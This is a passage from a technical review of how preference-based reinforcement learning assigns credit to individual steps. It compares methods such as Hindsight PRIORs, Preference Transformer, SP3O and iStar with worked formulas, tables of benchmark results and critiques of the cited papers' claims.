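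Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, from the reward network improved performance on Reacher almost in proportion to the number removed. Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor predictor of policy quality throughout, and some networks with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 percent.

Noisy labels made the confusion worse. Tien and colleagues tried randomly flipping 10 percent of the labels, a Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1, and two other labelling faults. Accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. This qualifies Yu's finding that errors near ties did little harm to LunarLander agents, since a Bradley–Terry judge errs mostly near ties. The rewards fitted to noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those fitted to clean labels on the states in the training data, but further from it on the states the agent visited once it began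 to optimise the fitted reward.

Hiding what the judge cares about from the reward network had the largest effect. In another feeding test, the policy succeeded 97.3 percent of the time when the reward network could observe the food and 4.0 percent when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy with the same restricted view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time, so only the reward network needed the missing information.

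Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for leaving the training distribution, which made performance even worse. They consider better coverage and repeated rounds of labelling more promising. The other option is to use information from outside the labels about which steps or features mattered.

### Importance from a world model

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take this information from a world model, a network trained to predict the next state from everything before it. Their world model is a transformer, which gives each earlier step an attention weight $\alpha_t$ that measures how heavily the prediction draws on it. They add up the predicted step rewards to get the trajectory's predicted return $\hat G$, divide that return among the steps in proportion to the weights, and penalise step rewards that differ from their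 share:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big(\hat r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha_t\,\hat G\big)^2$$

If the predicted return is 6 and three steps have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their targets are 3, 1.8 and 1.2. The labels still determine which trajectory should have the larger total, and the second term selects one of the many ways to divide that total among the steps.

They tested the method on six robot-arm tasks and three locomotion tasks, with simulated, error-free labels and five seeds. Relative to an agent trained on the true reward, it scored 0.66 on the arm tasks and 0.59 on locomotion. PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on, scored 0.56 and 0.48, and the best of the other methods scored 0.56 and 0.55. Weighting all steps equally did about as well as PEBBLE, so the gain came from the choice of weights. On the window-opening task, the method did better with 20 percent of the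 labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. This is some evidence, though from only one task, that a good guess about which steps matter can compensate for label noise.

Verma and Metcalf acknowledge their main assumption, that the steps a world model needs for prediction are the ones a person cares about. In the slide-deck task, the client's brief helps predict much of what follows, but it can't explain a preference between two decks made from the same brief. That preference may depend on an unreadable font chosen at the last step, which the world model doesn't need for prediction.

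The formula has two further weaknesses. Attention weights are never negative, so all the targets in a trajectory have the same sign, and the penalty discourages a negative reward for one bad step in a good deck. The targets also depend on the constant that the labels don't determine. Adding 1 to each of the three rewards changes no comparison between trajectories of equal length, but it raises the targets to 4.5, 2.7 and 1.8.

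### Similarity to an expert

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the weights from an expert demonstration. For each step of a labelled segment (a stretch of a trajectory) they find the most similar step in the demonstration and measure the distance $d_t$ between them. Closer steps get larger weights, and the weighted rewards replace the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry model:

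$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{k}e^{-d_k/\kappa}}, \qquad \hat R(\tau)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

The constant κ controls how unequal the weights are. A label now changes each step's reward in proportion to $w_t$, whereas the standard loss changes every step's reward equally.

With one demonstration and 200 simulated labels per task, the weighted fit averaged a 69 percent success rate over eight robot-arm tasks, compared with 42 percent for the standard fit and 56 percent for the best competitor that used preferences alone. That competitor, which learns from ranked lists, did better on two of the eight tasks. Each method was run with five seeds, and the spread between seeds was often above 10 points. Gao and colleagues also compared the fitted rewards with the true ones in one task. The standard fit gave most steps a middling reward, while the weighted fit reproduced the true pattern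 of many low rewards and a few high ones. The loss's gradient shrinks once the better trajectory is ahead but never reaches zero, so they are not quite right to explain the flat rewards by saying that the loss stops separating the two trajectories at that point.

They also put their expert-based weights into Verma and Metcalf's penalty. This variant averaged 36 percent on three tasks with 200 labels, compared with 61 percent when the weights were inside the preference model and about 32 percent for the standard fit. How a method uses the weights can therefore matter as much as their source.

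This weighting assumes that the steps most like an expert's decided the preference. The assumption is weakest when a mistake decided the preference. With κ = 0.7, the best setting tested, a blunder at distance 2 from the demonstration gets 6 percent of the weight of a step that matches the demonstration. If the agent deletes half the deck and the judge prefers the other trajectory for that reason, the label mostly lowers the rewards of the sensible steps around the deletion.

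### Weights learned from the labels

Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a demonstration nor a separate world model. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *PrefMMT*, it keeps the standard loss but scores a trajectory by

$$\hat R(\tau)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where a transformer learns both the weights and the rewards from the labels, and each reward may depend on all the steps so far. This lets the model represent a contradiction between slide 4 and slide 19. Zhao and colleagues extend the design by processing states and actions separately before combining them.

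The extra flexibility doesn't reduce the ambiguity, since the labels constrain only the weighted total. In a two-step trajectory, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with rewards of 4 and 2 give a score of 3, and so do weights of 0.25 and 0.75 with rewards of 8 and 1.33. The method relies on the right division happening to be the easiest for the network to learn.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, this often failed. With 200 simulated labels, Preference Transformer averaged a 39 percent success rate, slightly below the standard fit, and never succeeded at one of the eight tasks. With 200 labels from experienced human annotators on each of two tasks, it reached 19 and 39 percent, while the expert-weighted method reached 56 and 70 percent. These results come from a competitor and used very few labels, and a transformer may need more.

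### Asking the judge why

A judge can also supply the missing information directly. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people compare paths of a simulated off-road robot and tick the reasons for each choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. One network encodes each step. From that encoding, one output predicts the step's reward and another, which reads the average over all steps, predicts the reasons. The loss is

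$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

The second term penalises wrong predictions of the ticked reasons. The third penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. Nayak and colleagues include it because preferences don't uniquely identify the step rewards.

With 350 labelled pairs, adding the fitted reward to the robot's ordinary task reward raised success from 67.5 to 77.5 percent and shortened the average path by about 1 percent. But this compares a robot trained on the task reward alone with one that also had the complete fitted reward, so it doesn't measure what the reasons contributed beyond the preferences.

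Reasons should help most with features that occur together. If a judge ticks "matches the client's colours" and not "has the logo", that gives evidence that no comparison of the same decks could. But the reason term only trains the shared encoding, so the reward output can still use the logo. A reason attached to a whole path also doesn't show at which step it applied. The method also assumes that people know and report what influenced their choices.

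### Starting from a written reward

Often someone can write down a rough reward function that is mostly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps such a function and learns only a correction g, which it adds to the reward of each transition. If the written reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, the fit could raise the rewards in the better one or lower those in the worse one, and the label doesn't determine which. The method adds two penalties to the standard loss:

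$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\operatorname{mean}}\big[g(\tau^1)^2+g(\tau^2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\operatorname{mean}}\big[g(\tau^{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

where g(τ) is the sum of the corrections along a trajectory. The first penalty discourages corrections where the written reward already agrees with the judge. The second discourages raising the better trajectory, so the fit mostly lowers the worse one. On four tasks with rewards that agents are known to exploit, the method matched or beat every alternative tested and needed far fewer preferences.

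This choice suits rewards that are too generous, such as one that gives credit for tomatoes that only look watered. If the written reward omits something good, the penalties push in the wrong direction, so the method reduces λ₁ and λ₂ from round to round. The penalties apply to trajectory totals, so corrections of +5 and −5 within one trajectory would cancel out and not be penalized.

### Short segments or whole trajectories

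A label on two five-step segments concerns ten steps instead of sixty, and the judge can give more labels in the same viewing time. In theory the gain is large, because Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments of every length determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, without even a potential-based shift left undetermined. Those comparisons include a single step against no step at all, and the proof assumes that the judge counts only the reward inside each segment.

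The drawback is that a segment leaves out what happens afterwards. If fetching the annual report at step 3 helps at step 12, a segment that ends at step 7 includes the step spent fetching it but not the benefit, so the judge has to guess what happens later.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a method that trains a policy on segment comparisons without fitting a reward, analyse this trade-off. They assume that the judge values a segment of L steps by the rewards it shows plus an estimate of everything that would follow, and that this estimate is wrong by at most ν. Suppose the judge has time to watch N steps in total. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is then at most

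$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first part is sampling error. It grows with L because longer segments mean fewer of them. The second part is the judge's misjudgement of the future, which the discount factor shrinks as the segment gets longer. With γ = 0.9, N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ν = 2, the bound is lowest at 23 steps:

| Segment length | Sampling error | Misjudged future | Bound |
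|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 23 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 1.36 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

With four times the viewing time, the best length rises to 31 steps. Assmus and colleagues found that the best length also increased with the viewing budget on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They tried eight lengths from 5 to 40 steps at six budgets, averaging over 4,000 seeds.

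The bound is more useful for understanding the shape of the trade-off than for choosing a segment length. It concerns the average value of a policy, not the credit of individual steps. It treats the judge's impressions as numbers, which leaves out the error of recovering them from yes-or-no labels. (The experiments on simulated robots used 50 simulated judgements per pair to recover them.) The bound becomes infinite at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models. The program also gave the simulated judge the discounted rewards that actually followed each segment. Human judges would have to guess these, so the best length for them could be quite different.

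*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories, of 100 to 5,760 steps, to make its labels more realistic, although this makes credit assignment harder. The labels come from a program that compares total rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* had found that total reward predicts people's choices between short segments less well than regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. Regret would have taken too much computation in these tasks, but in a deterministic environment it gives the same labels as total reward when the whole trajectories being compared share a start state and an end state.

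The potential-based shift explains why. In a deterministic environment with γ = 1, the advantages under the best policy add up over a segment to

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

where V* is the value of a state under that policy and regret is the negative of this sum. The two rules differ by a shift whose potential is V*. Two whole trajectories with the same start and end cancel it, so it no longer matters which rule the judge follows. In short segments it doesn't cancel, and a fit that assumes the wrong rule will credit steps for the value of the places where the segments happened to start and stop.

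## Crediting steps without fitting an explicit reward function

Fitting a reward function to the comparisons gives the agent something to exploit, as happened with the spinning arm in Reacher. The comparisons can also be used to update the policy directly. Yu credits each action with its average result in comparisons of what happened afterwards. Assmus and colleagues credit the actions in a short segment with the amount by which judges prefer that segment to another. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtain step rewards from the probabilities of a second language model.

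### Comparing what is left of each attempt

Yu starts K attempts from the same state and lets them run independently. At time t, a judge compares every pair of attempts still running on what happens from t onwards. The label $c_t^{ij}$ is +1 if attempt i does better than attempt j from there, −1 if it does worse and 0 for a tie. With $n_t$ attempts still running, the advantage of the action that attempt i takes at time t is its average label:

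$$\hat A_t^i=\frac{1}{n_t-1}\sum_{j\neq i}c_t^{ij}$$

Suppose four attempts at a deck have rewards-to-go of 5, 3, 3 and 1 at step 10. Their actions at that step get advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1. The attempt with 5 may still be the worst overall if its first nine steps were bad. Labels on whole attempts would count against all of its actions, but comparing rewards-to-go gives its strong finish positive credit.

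Comparing attempts at every step takes far more labels than comparing whole attempts. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, so if each attempt has 30 steps, the judge must give 840 labels instead of 28. At each step, the judge also has to assess the rest of an attempt separately from what came before.

Labeling every step adds useful information only if the ranking changes along the way. If the finished deck's grade is the only reward, the reward-to-go equals that grade at every step, so all 30 rounds of error-free comparisons give the same order. Acrobot is similar because an attempt loses a point at each step until the arm reaches its target, so the faster attempt is ahead throughout. With five seeds, whole-attempt labels scored −87 there, about the same as per-step labels at −86. On HalfCheetah, which gives rewards at every step, whole-attempt labels scored −39 after 2 million steps and per-step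 labels scored 1,094.

The same gap appeared on HalfCheetah with numerical scores. GRPO scored 2 when it credited every step with the whole attempt's return, and 1,123 when it credited each step with its reward-to-go. The improvement therefore came from judging the rest of the attempt at many points, and it made little difference whether those judgements were scores or comparisons.

### What the update optimises

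Let $p_t$ be the chance that an attempt is still running at time t, and let G′ and T′ be the reward-to-go and length of another, independent attempt by the same policy. Two quantities describe the comparison at time t:

$$u_t(x)=P(G'_t<x\mid T'>t)-P(G'_t>x\mid T'>t), \qquad c_t=1-(1-p_t)^{K-1}$$

The first is the win rate of a reward-to-go of x against attempts that are still running. The second is the chance that at least one opponent is still running. Yu proves that with error-free labels, the expected update from a group of K attempts is

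$$E[g]=K\sum_t E\big[\mathbf 1\{T>t\}\;c_t\,u_t(G_t)\,\psi_t\big]$$

where $\psi_t$ is again the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. The ordinary policy gradient has the reward-to-go, minus a baseline, in place of $c_tu_t(G_t)$. The comparison update thus replaces the reward-to-go with its win rate among the attempts still running, and gives less weight to late steps that few attempts reach. With eight attempts, $c_t$ is 0.99 if half of them last until t and 0.52 if a tenth do.

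The proof holds attempt i fixed. Its opponents are then independent draws from the same policy, so its average label against any still running is $u_t(G_t)$. If none are still running, the advantage is zero. Yu checked the formula against 400,000 simulated groups in each of five small random environments. Every component agreed to within about two standard errors. Without $c_t$, the formula was off by 14 to 124 standard errors.

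A higher win rate doesn't always mean a higher average return. The update ranks actions by their true values if the environment is deterministic and the policy makes no random choices after time t. When Yu let policies act randomly throughout, the update misordered 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions in deterministic environments. The updates at different times need not add up to the gradient of any single objective, and Yu leaves open whether training converges to the best policy in general.

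### Subtracting what the states predict

Attempts compared at the same step are usually in different states. If one attempt has the client's new annual report by step 10 and another doesn't, the first will usually do better whatever it does at step 10, so its action at that step gets credit for an advantage the attempt already had.

The critic from Yu's tests of label errors corrects for this. It gives each state a number V, fitted to the same labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, and $\sigma(V(s^i_t)-V(s^j_t))$ is the predicted chance that attempt i does better from t onwards. The new advantage subtracts the predicted label from the observed one:

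$$\tilde A_t^i=\frac{1}{n_t-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[c_t^{ij}-\big(2\sigma(V(s^i_t)-V(s^j_t))-1\big)\Big]$$

If the critic estimates a 90 percent chance that the attempt with the report wins, the predicted label is 0.8. The credit is then 0.2 for a win and −1.8 for a loss.

Yu computes the current advantages with a critic fitted to earlier batches, and only then fits the critic to the current labels. For a given state, $\psi_t$ averages to zero over the actions the policy might take, so subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged. If the critic were fitted to the current labels first, its predictions would depend on the action, because those labels do. In the extreme case, it would memorise every label and reduce every advantage to zero.

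### Results over ten seeds

Yu compared these updates with four other methods. GRPO used the numerical reward-to-go at each step. PPO used numerical rewards and its own critic. A third method fitted a step reward to the same comparisons and trained PPO on it. The fourth, SPO, is a self-play method that scores each attempt by its win rate against 64 recent attempts and divides that score equally among the steps. A program computed all the comparisons from the true rewards. The table gives final returns with 95 percent confidence intervals.

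| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step comparisons | 1,481 ± 162 | 1,881 ± 414 | 262 ± 4 | −128 ± 94 |
| Per-step comparisons with critic | 2,196 ± 523 | 2,114 ± 171 | 258 ± 12 | −86 ± 3 |
| GRPO, numerical rewards | 1,622 ± 208 | 1,914 ± 417 | 252 ± 13 | −129 ± 93 |
| Fitted reward with PPO | 2,371 ± 690 | 1,827 ± 162 | 205 ± 11 | −208 ± 110 |
| SPO | 1,310 ± 363 | 2,564 ± 688 | 102 ± 47 | −126 ± 94 |
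| PPO, numerical rewards | 4,488 ± 1,026 | 1,761 ± 302 | 235 ± 18 | −82 ± 1 |

PPO trained for 3 million steps on LunarLander, compared with 2 million for the other methods, and its Acrobot figure comes from five seeds.

No difference between GRPO and comparisons without the critic was significant, but this doesn't establish that they perform equally well. Yu also tested whether the two were equivalent, meaning that their performance differed by no more than 10 percent of GRPO's improvement over a random policy. Yu found equivalence only on LunarLander. On the other three tasks, the results varied too much between seeds to tell.

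PPO scored about twice as much as the best per-step comparison method on HalfCheetah. PPO's critic may explain more of this gap than its access to numerical rewards. That access probably isn't the main reason, because GRPO also had it and did no better than comparisons. But PPO also had a critic when it trained on the fitted reward, and it scored only 2,371, even though that reward ranked 99 percent of the comparisons correctly. On LunarLander, comparisons without the critic significantly outperformed PPO after equally long training.

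Fitting a reward to the same labels gave comparable results overall and was significantly worse only on LunarLander, where a reward for each state and action could reproduce only about 70 percent of the comparisons. SPO had the highest average on Hopper and the lowest on LunarLander. In DoorKey, a small grid world that gives a reward only at the goal, SPO learned 22 percent more slowly than per-step comparisons, though every SPO run eventually succeeded.

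The critic significantly improved results on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper. Yu also tried using a learned model for the whole advantage, with the model predicting how each action would compare with the policy's average. This version learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps and then declined, finishing at 798 on HalfCheetah and 522 on Hopper. The model's accuracy on pairs stayed at about 67 percent throughout. Yu attributes the decline to the policy exploiting errors in how the model ranked actions, which accuracy at ranking states doesn't measure. Adding the observed comparison back as a correction prevented the decline.

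The method can work with fewer labels, depending on which comparisons are labeled. Yu compared all pairs at every tenth step and gave the actions in between the same advantage. This used about 10 percent of the labels and, without the critic, kept 99 percent of the full-budget return on HalfCheetah and all of it on LunarLander. With the critic, it kept only 77 percent on HalfCheetah. Comparing each attempt with one random opponent at every step used about 15 percent of the labels but kept only 81 percent of the return without the critic. A single opponent makes each advantage a noisy +1 or −1, whereas the reward-to-go changes little over ten steps, so nearby steps can share an advantage.

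Ten percent of the labels is still a lot for a human judge to provide, about a million on HalfCheetah. Eight attempts running in parallel there produce 28 labels for every eight steps, or 10.5 million labels over 3 million steps.

In a five-seed pilot, Yu replaced the program with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ranked the attempts every 20 steps. The lander now had to finish on the left half of the pad, which the written reward didn't require. In the first version, every attempt crashed because nearly all the early comparisons were between two crashes and the descriptions omitted speed and leg contact. With better descriptions, 99 percent of the attempts that didn't crash finished on the left, but only 27 percent of all attempts landed, compared with 92 percent when exact labels were used at the same intervals.

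### A policy gradient from segments

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, also updates the policy without a fitted reward, but the segments it compares can start anywhere. For each pair it asks for M judgements and converts the share that favour the first segment, $\hat p$, back into a difference in quality by inverting the logistic function:

$$D=\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

If 35 of 50 judgements favour the first segment, D is 0.85. One judgement would not be enough, because $\hat p$ would be 0 or 1 and D would be infinite.

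The next step estimates how much better a new policy is than the previous one, using segments that an older reference policy produced. The probability of a segment is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. In the ratio between two policies the transition probabilities cancel, so the algorithm can reweight old segments without knowing how the environment behaves. For a pair of segments with L steps each, the estimate is

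$$D\prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}$$

averaged over all pairs. Only the first segment's factors depend on the new policy. At the start of an update all three policies are the same and every ratio is 1, so the gradient for one pair reduces to

$$D\sum_{k=1}^{L}\psi^1_k$$

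All L actions in the first segment therefore get the same credit, D. Shorter segments make the credit more local, but the judge must estimate more of what comes later. The second segment acts as a baseline. Because it is independent of the first segment's actions, it adds no bias, but it can add variance by starting in a much better or worse state.

Assmus and colleagues prove that this gives the correct gradient direction even in stochastic environments. They treat each segment as a short episode whose last step earns the full action value under the current policy, so that consequences after the segment still count. They also sample segments from different parts of a trajectory with discounted weights, so that the starting states match those that matter for the policy's value. The gradient for these short episodes, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma^L)$, then equals the true policy gradient. This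 result is exact only while the current policy equals the reference policy, so SP3O limits how far the ratios can move during training.

SP3O was tested on simulated robots against Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, three methods that use whole trajectories and no fitted reward. The experiments varied episode length and averaged results over 100 seeds. As episodes got longer, SP3O's reward per step rose on Ant and Swimmer and stayed constant on HalfCheetah. All three competitors got worse on Swimmer, and ZPG got worse in all three environments. At the longest horizon, at least one of SP3O's three segment lengths beat every competitor in each environment. This comparison somewhat favours SP3O because it had three chances to win.

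The experiment gave SP3O the same viewing time as Online DPO and P3O, but more labels. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps form 45 pairs, or 90,000 steps of viewing. The same viewing time covers 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. At 50 judgements per pair, each update uses 112,500 judgements for segments and 2,250 for whole trajectories. The results show an advantage for SP3O if people can judge short segments as quickly per step as long ones, but not that one segment label is more useful than one trajectory label.

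Assmus and colleagues also trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, treating each sentence as a segment. A toxicity classifier scored the texts, and a program labeled a text as preferred if it scored at least 0.05 lower than the other. On texts of 64 tokens, SP3O did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. With 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster while the other two slowed down.

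### Step rewards from a language model's probabilities

iStar, a method from Liu and colleagues, compares whole trajectories but gives each step its own reward. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model.

DPO starts from a policy that maximises quality while staying close to an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, with a penalty of strength β for moving away. For a task x, the best such policy gives each trajectory the probability

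$$\pi^*(\tau\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau\mid x)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the quality gives

$$R(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Two attempts at the same task share Z(x), so it cancels when their difference enters the Bradley–Terry formula. A trajectory's probability is again a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities, and the latter cancel in the ratio. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

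$$P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_\phi(a^1_t)-\sum_t r_\phi(a^2_t)\Big), \qquad r_\phi(a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}$$

Here $o_{1:t}$ is everything the agent has observed so far, and $\pi_\phi$ is a second language model that Liu and colleagues train on the trajectory pairs. An action gets a positive reward if this model gives it a higher probability than the old policy does. Suppose the old policy fetches the new annual report half the time and reuses last year's the other half, and training raises the second model's probability of fetching to 0.6. With β = 1, fetching gets a reward of log 1.2 = 0.18 and reusing last year's report gets log 0.8 = −0.22.

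This is the same loss as in the standard procedure, with the reward written as a ratio of probabilities, so "without a reward function" means only that no separate network outputs a reward. In this form, we can't add a constant to all the step rewards, because the second model's probabilities must add up to one in every state. This removes one ambiguity, but the labels still can't separate two steps that always occur together.

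The derivation also assumes that the policy can make any trajectory more probable. This assumption fails when success depends on whether a website happens to be down, because the agent can't control that. Assmus and colleagues point out that DPO extends to multi-step tasks only when transitions are deterministic.

Liu and colleagues normalise the step rewards across all steps of all attempts at the same task, which gives a step advantage $A^S$. They add it to the usual group-normalised advantage of the whole episode, $A^E$:

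$$A(a_t)=A^E(\tau)+\alpha A^S(a_t)$$

In a failed attempt with $A^E=-0.8$, a useful step with $A^S=+1.2$ has a combined advantage of +0.4 if α = 1. A smaller α might leave the combined advantage negative.

### Whether noise in the outcome carries over

Liu and colleagues use the outcome reward to label their pairs, so errors in that reward carry over into the step rewards. On WebShop (a simulated shopping website) and VisualSokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), a trajectory counts as positive if its success rate is above 0. On SOTOPIA (a set of role-played conversations), its goal score must be above 6 out of 10.

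Like ranking, the threshold limits the effect of extreme scores, but an error that moves a score across it affects the update twice. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail and the checker passes one by mistake. That attempt gets a large positive episode advantage, and every positive–negative pair from the group has the wrong winner. The second model then learns to reward whatever distinguishes the false success from the other seven. An independent judge could supply the pairs instead, since the loss only requires a label for which trajectory is better, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

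Their main results are for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters and are averaged over three seeds. RLOO is similar to GRPO but uses the average reward of the other attempts as its baseline. GiGPO also compares actions taken in identical states across different attempts.

| Method | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1% | 86.3 ± 0.6% |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7% | 85.6 ± 2.8% |
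| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9% | 85.9 ± 2.6% |
| RLOO with implicit step rewards | 86.5 ± 2.8% | 91.7 ± 1.2% |

These are each method's best validation scores, so all of them are somewhat inflated. The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the spread between seeds, but the improvement over RLOO is clear on both tasks.

On SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, a Llama model's goal score rose from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06 when the model was paired with itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it was paired with GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2 and 7 percent, although Liu and colleagues describe them as 14 and 48 percent.

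The ablations used one seed each. Success rates on WebShop and VisualSokoban were 76.6 and 85.9 percent with RLOO alone, 81.3 and 88.3 percent when the step rewards were included in the outcome reward before normalisation, 82.0 and 89.1 percent with a separate reward for every token, and 89.1 and 93.0 percent with the full method. On VisualSokoban, the puzzle's own step penalties gave 87.5 percent, so the learned step rewards were more useful than the ones the designers had written.

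### Good steps in failed runs

If an agent fetches the right figures at step 3 but deletes half the deck at step 25, and a judge prefers another run, the label counts against both actions. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) raises this objection to pairing whole runs and cites a 6.5 percent loss from research on TGPO, a method for training web agents.

*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) merges identical states from different runs into a tree and compares the actions that branch off from each state. On 50 Chinese shopping tasks, TGPO succeeded 78.6 percent of the time and DPO succeeded 72.1 percent. But the DPO baseline already used step labels from the tree, so the paper doesn't support using this 6.5-point difference to measure how much performance is lost by pairing whole runs. The difference reflects TGPO's extra weighting of important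 decisions. It is also about the size of the standard error of a success rate on 50 tasks, roughly 6 points for a single evaluation.

Another comparison in the same paper is closer to the question. KTO, which learns from examples marked good or bad, treated every step of a failed run as bad and every step of a successful run as good. This gave contradictory labels in 38.7 percent of cases on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, and in 27.0 percent on the shopping tasks. Replacing them with labels from the tree raised success from 27.1 to 34.4 percent on Online-Mind2Web and from 72.9 to 77.6 percent on the shopping tasks. However, KTO doesn't use pairs, so this measures the harm from labelling steps by the whole run's outcome.

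*TAPO* (2026), which trains agents to search with text and images, states the objection formally. Let $p^+$ be the chance that a run succeeds after a given step. The step's value is then

$$Q=p^+\,E[A\mid\text{success}]+(1-p^+)\,E[A\mid\text{failure}]$$

*TAPO* says that GRPO omits the first term. This is true within a single failed run, but the same step also occurs in successful runs and gets positive credit there, so the average over many runs includes both terms. *TAPO* also counts a step as useful whenever $p^+$ is above zero. A step that cuts the chance of success from 50 to 5 percent would therefore count as useful, even though it should get negative credit.

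Whole-run pairs work the same way. Suppose winning runs fetch the new annual report 60 percent of the time and losing runs 40 percent. Only the winner fetches it in 36 percent of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), which counts for the step, and only the loser does in 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), which counts against it. In the other 48 percent, both runs or neither fetch it, so the step's credit doesn't change. The average effect is +0.2 per pair, so with enough pairs the good step gets positive credit even though it also appears in losing runs.

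The result is unreliable with few pairs. If every pair has equal weight, seven independent pairs push the policy away from fetching about 15 percent of the time, while a hundred do so well under 1 percent of the time. But pairs from the same group of attempts aren't independent. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, all seven pairs share the same winner. This raises the overall chance of pushing the policy in the wrong direction to 39 percent, because no pair can favour fetching if that winner happened to reuse last year's report.

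The calculation also assumes that the step is recognisably the same in different runs. A language-model agent chooses each action based on everything before it, and that context is rarely identical in two runs, so cancellation depends on the network treating similar contexts alike.

*SafeBranch* (2026), which trains embodied agents to act safely, found that training on whole-run pairs can fail completely. DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe runs left results close to the untrained baseline on every test set, and on one benchmark the rate of safe successes fell to zero. Using only runs that completed the task didn't help. Training with the same type of loss on pairs of actions that branched from the same state did improve safety.

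iStar also pairs whole runs, but training with its step rewards worked better than training with outcome rewards alone. It collects new pairs from the current policy at every update, which gives errors more chances to cancel, and it keeps the episode advantage alongside the step rewards. The papers use different tasks and models, so they don't show which of these differences matters.

Penalizing failure doesn't solve the problem. *PGPO* (2026) describes a version of GiGPO that gave failed runs −10 instead of 0 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Compared with the original reward, this made the credit for steps in failed runs more varied, but it lowered the success rate from 90.2 to 50.5 percent on familiar tasks and from 84.8 to 39.4 percent on unfamiliar ones.

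Comparing actions from the same state avoids most of the objection, but it works only where states recur. Chen and colleagues can merge two web pages if their addresses match and the pages either have identical screenshots or lead to the same sequence of actions. In Yu's robot tasks only the starting state recurs, so GiGPO could compare actions only from that state and scored 334 on HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues left GiGPO out of their SOTOPIA tests because open-ended conversations rarely reach the same state twice.

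## How much data whole-trajectory feedback needs

With enough pairs, a helpful step gets positive credit even if it also appears in losing runs. The number of pairs needed depends on the length of the task, which steps the data include, and how the quality of the whole run depends on its parts. In learning theory, an upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm needs no more than a certain amount of data. A lower bound means that on at least one problem, every algorithm needs at least a certain amount.

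### Covering steps and covering trajectories

An agent that learns offline has only a fixed set of n trajectories, which some earlier policy μ collected. It can judge a new policy π only if the data include the steps that π would take. Let $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the chance that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let H, the horizon, be the number of steps. State-action coverage is then

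$$C(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)}$$

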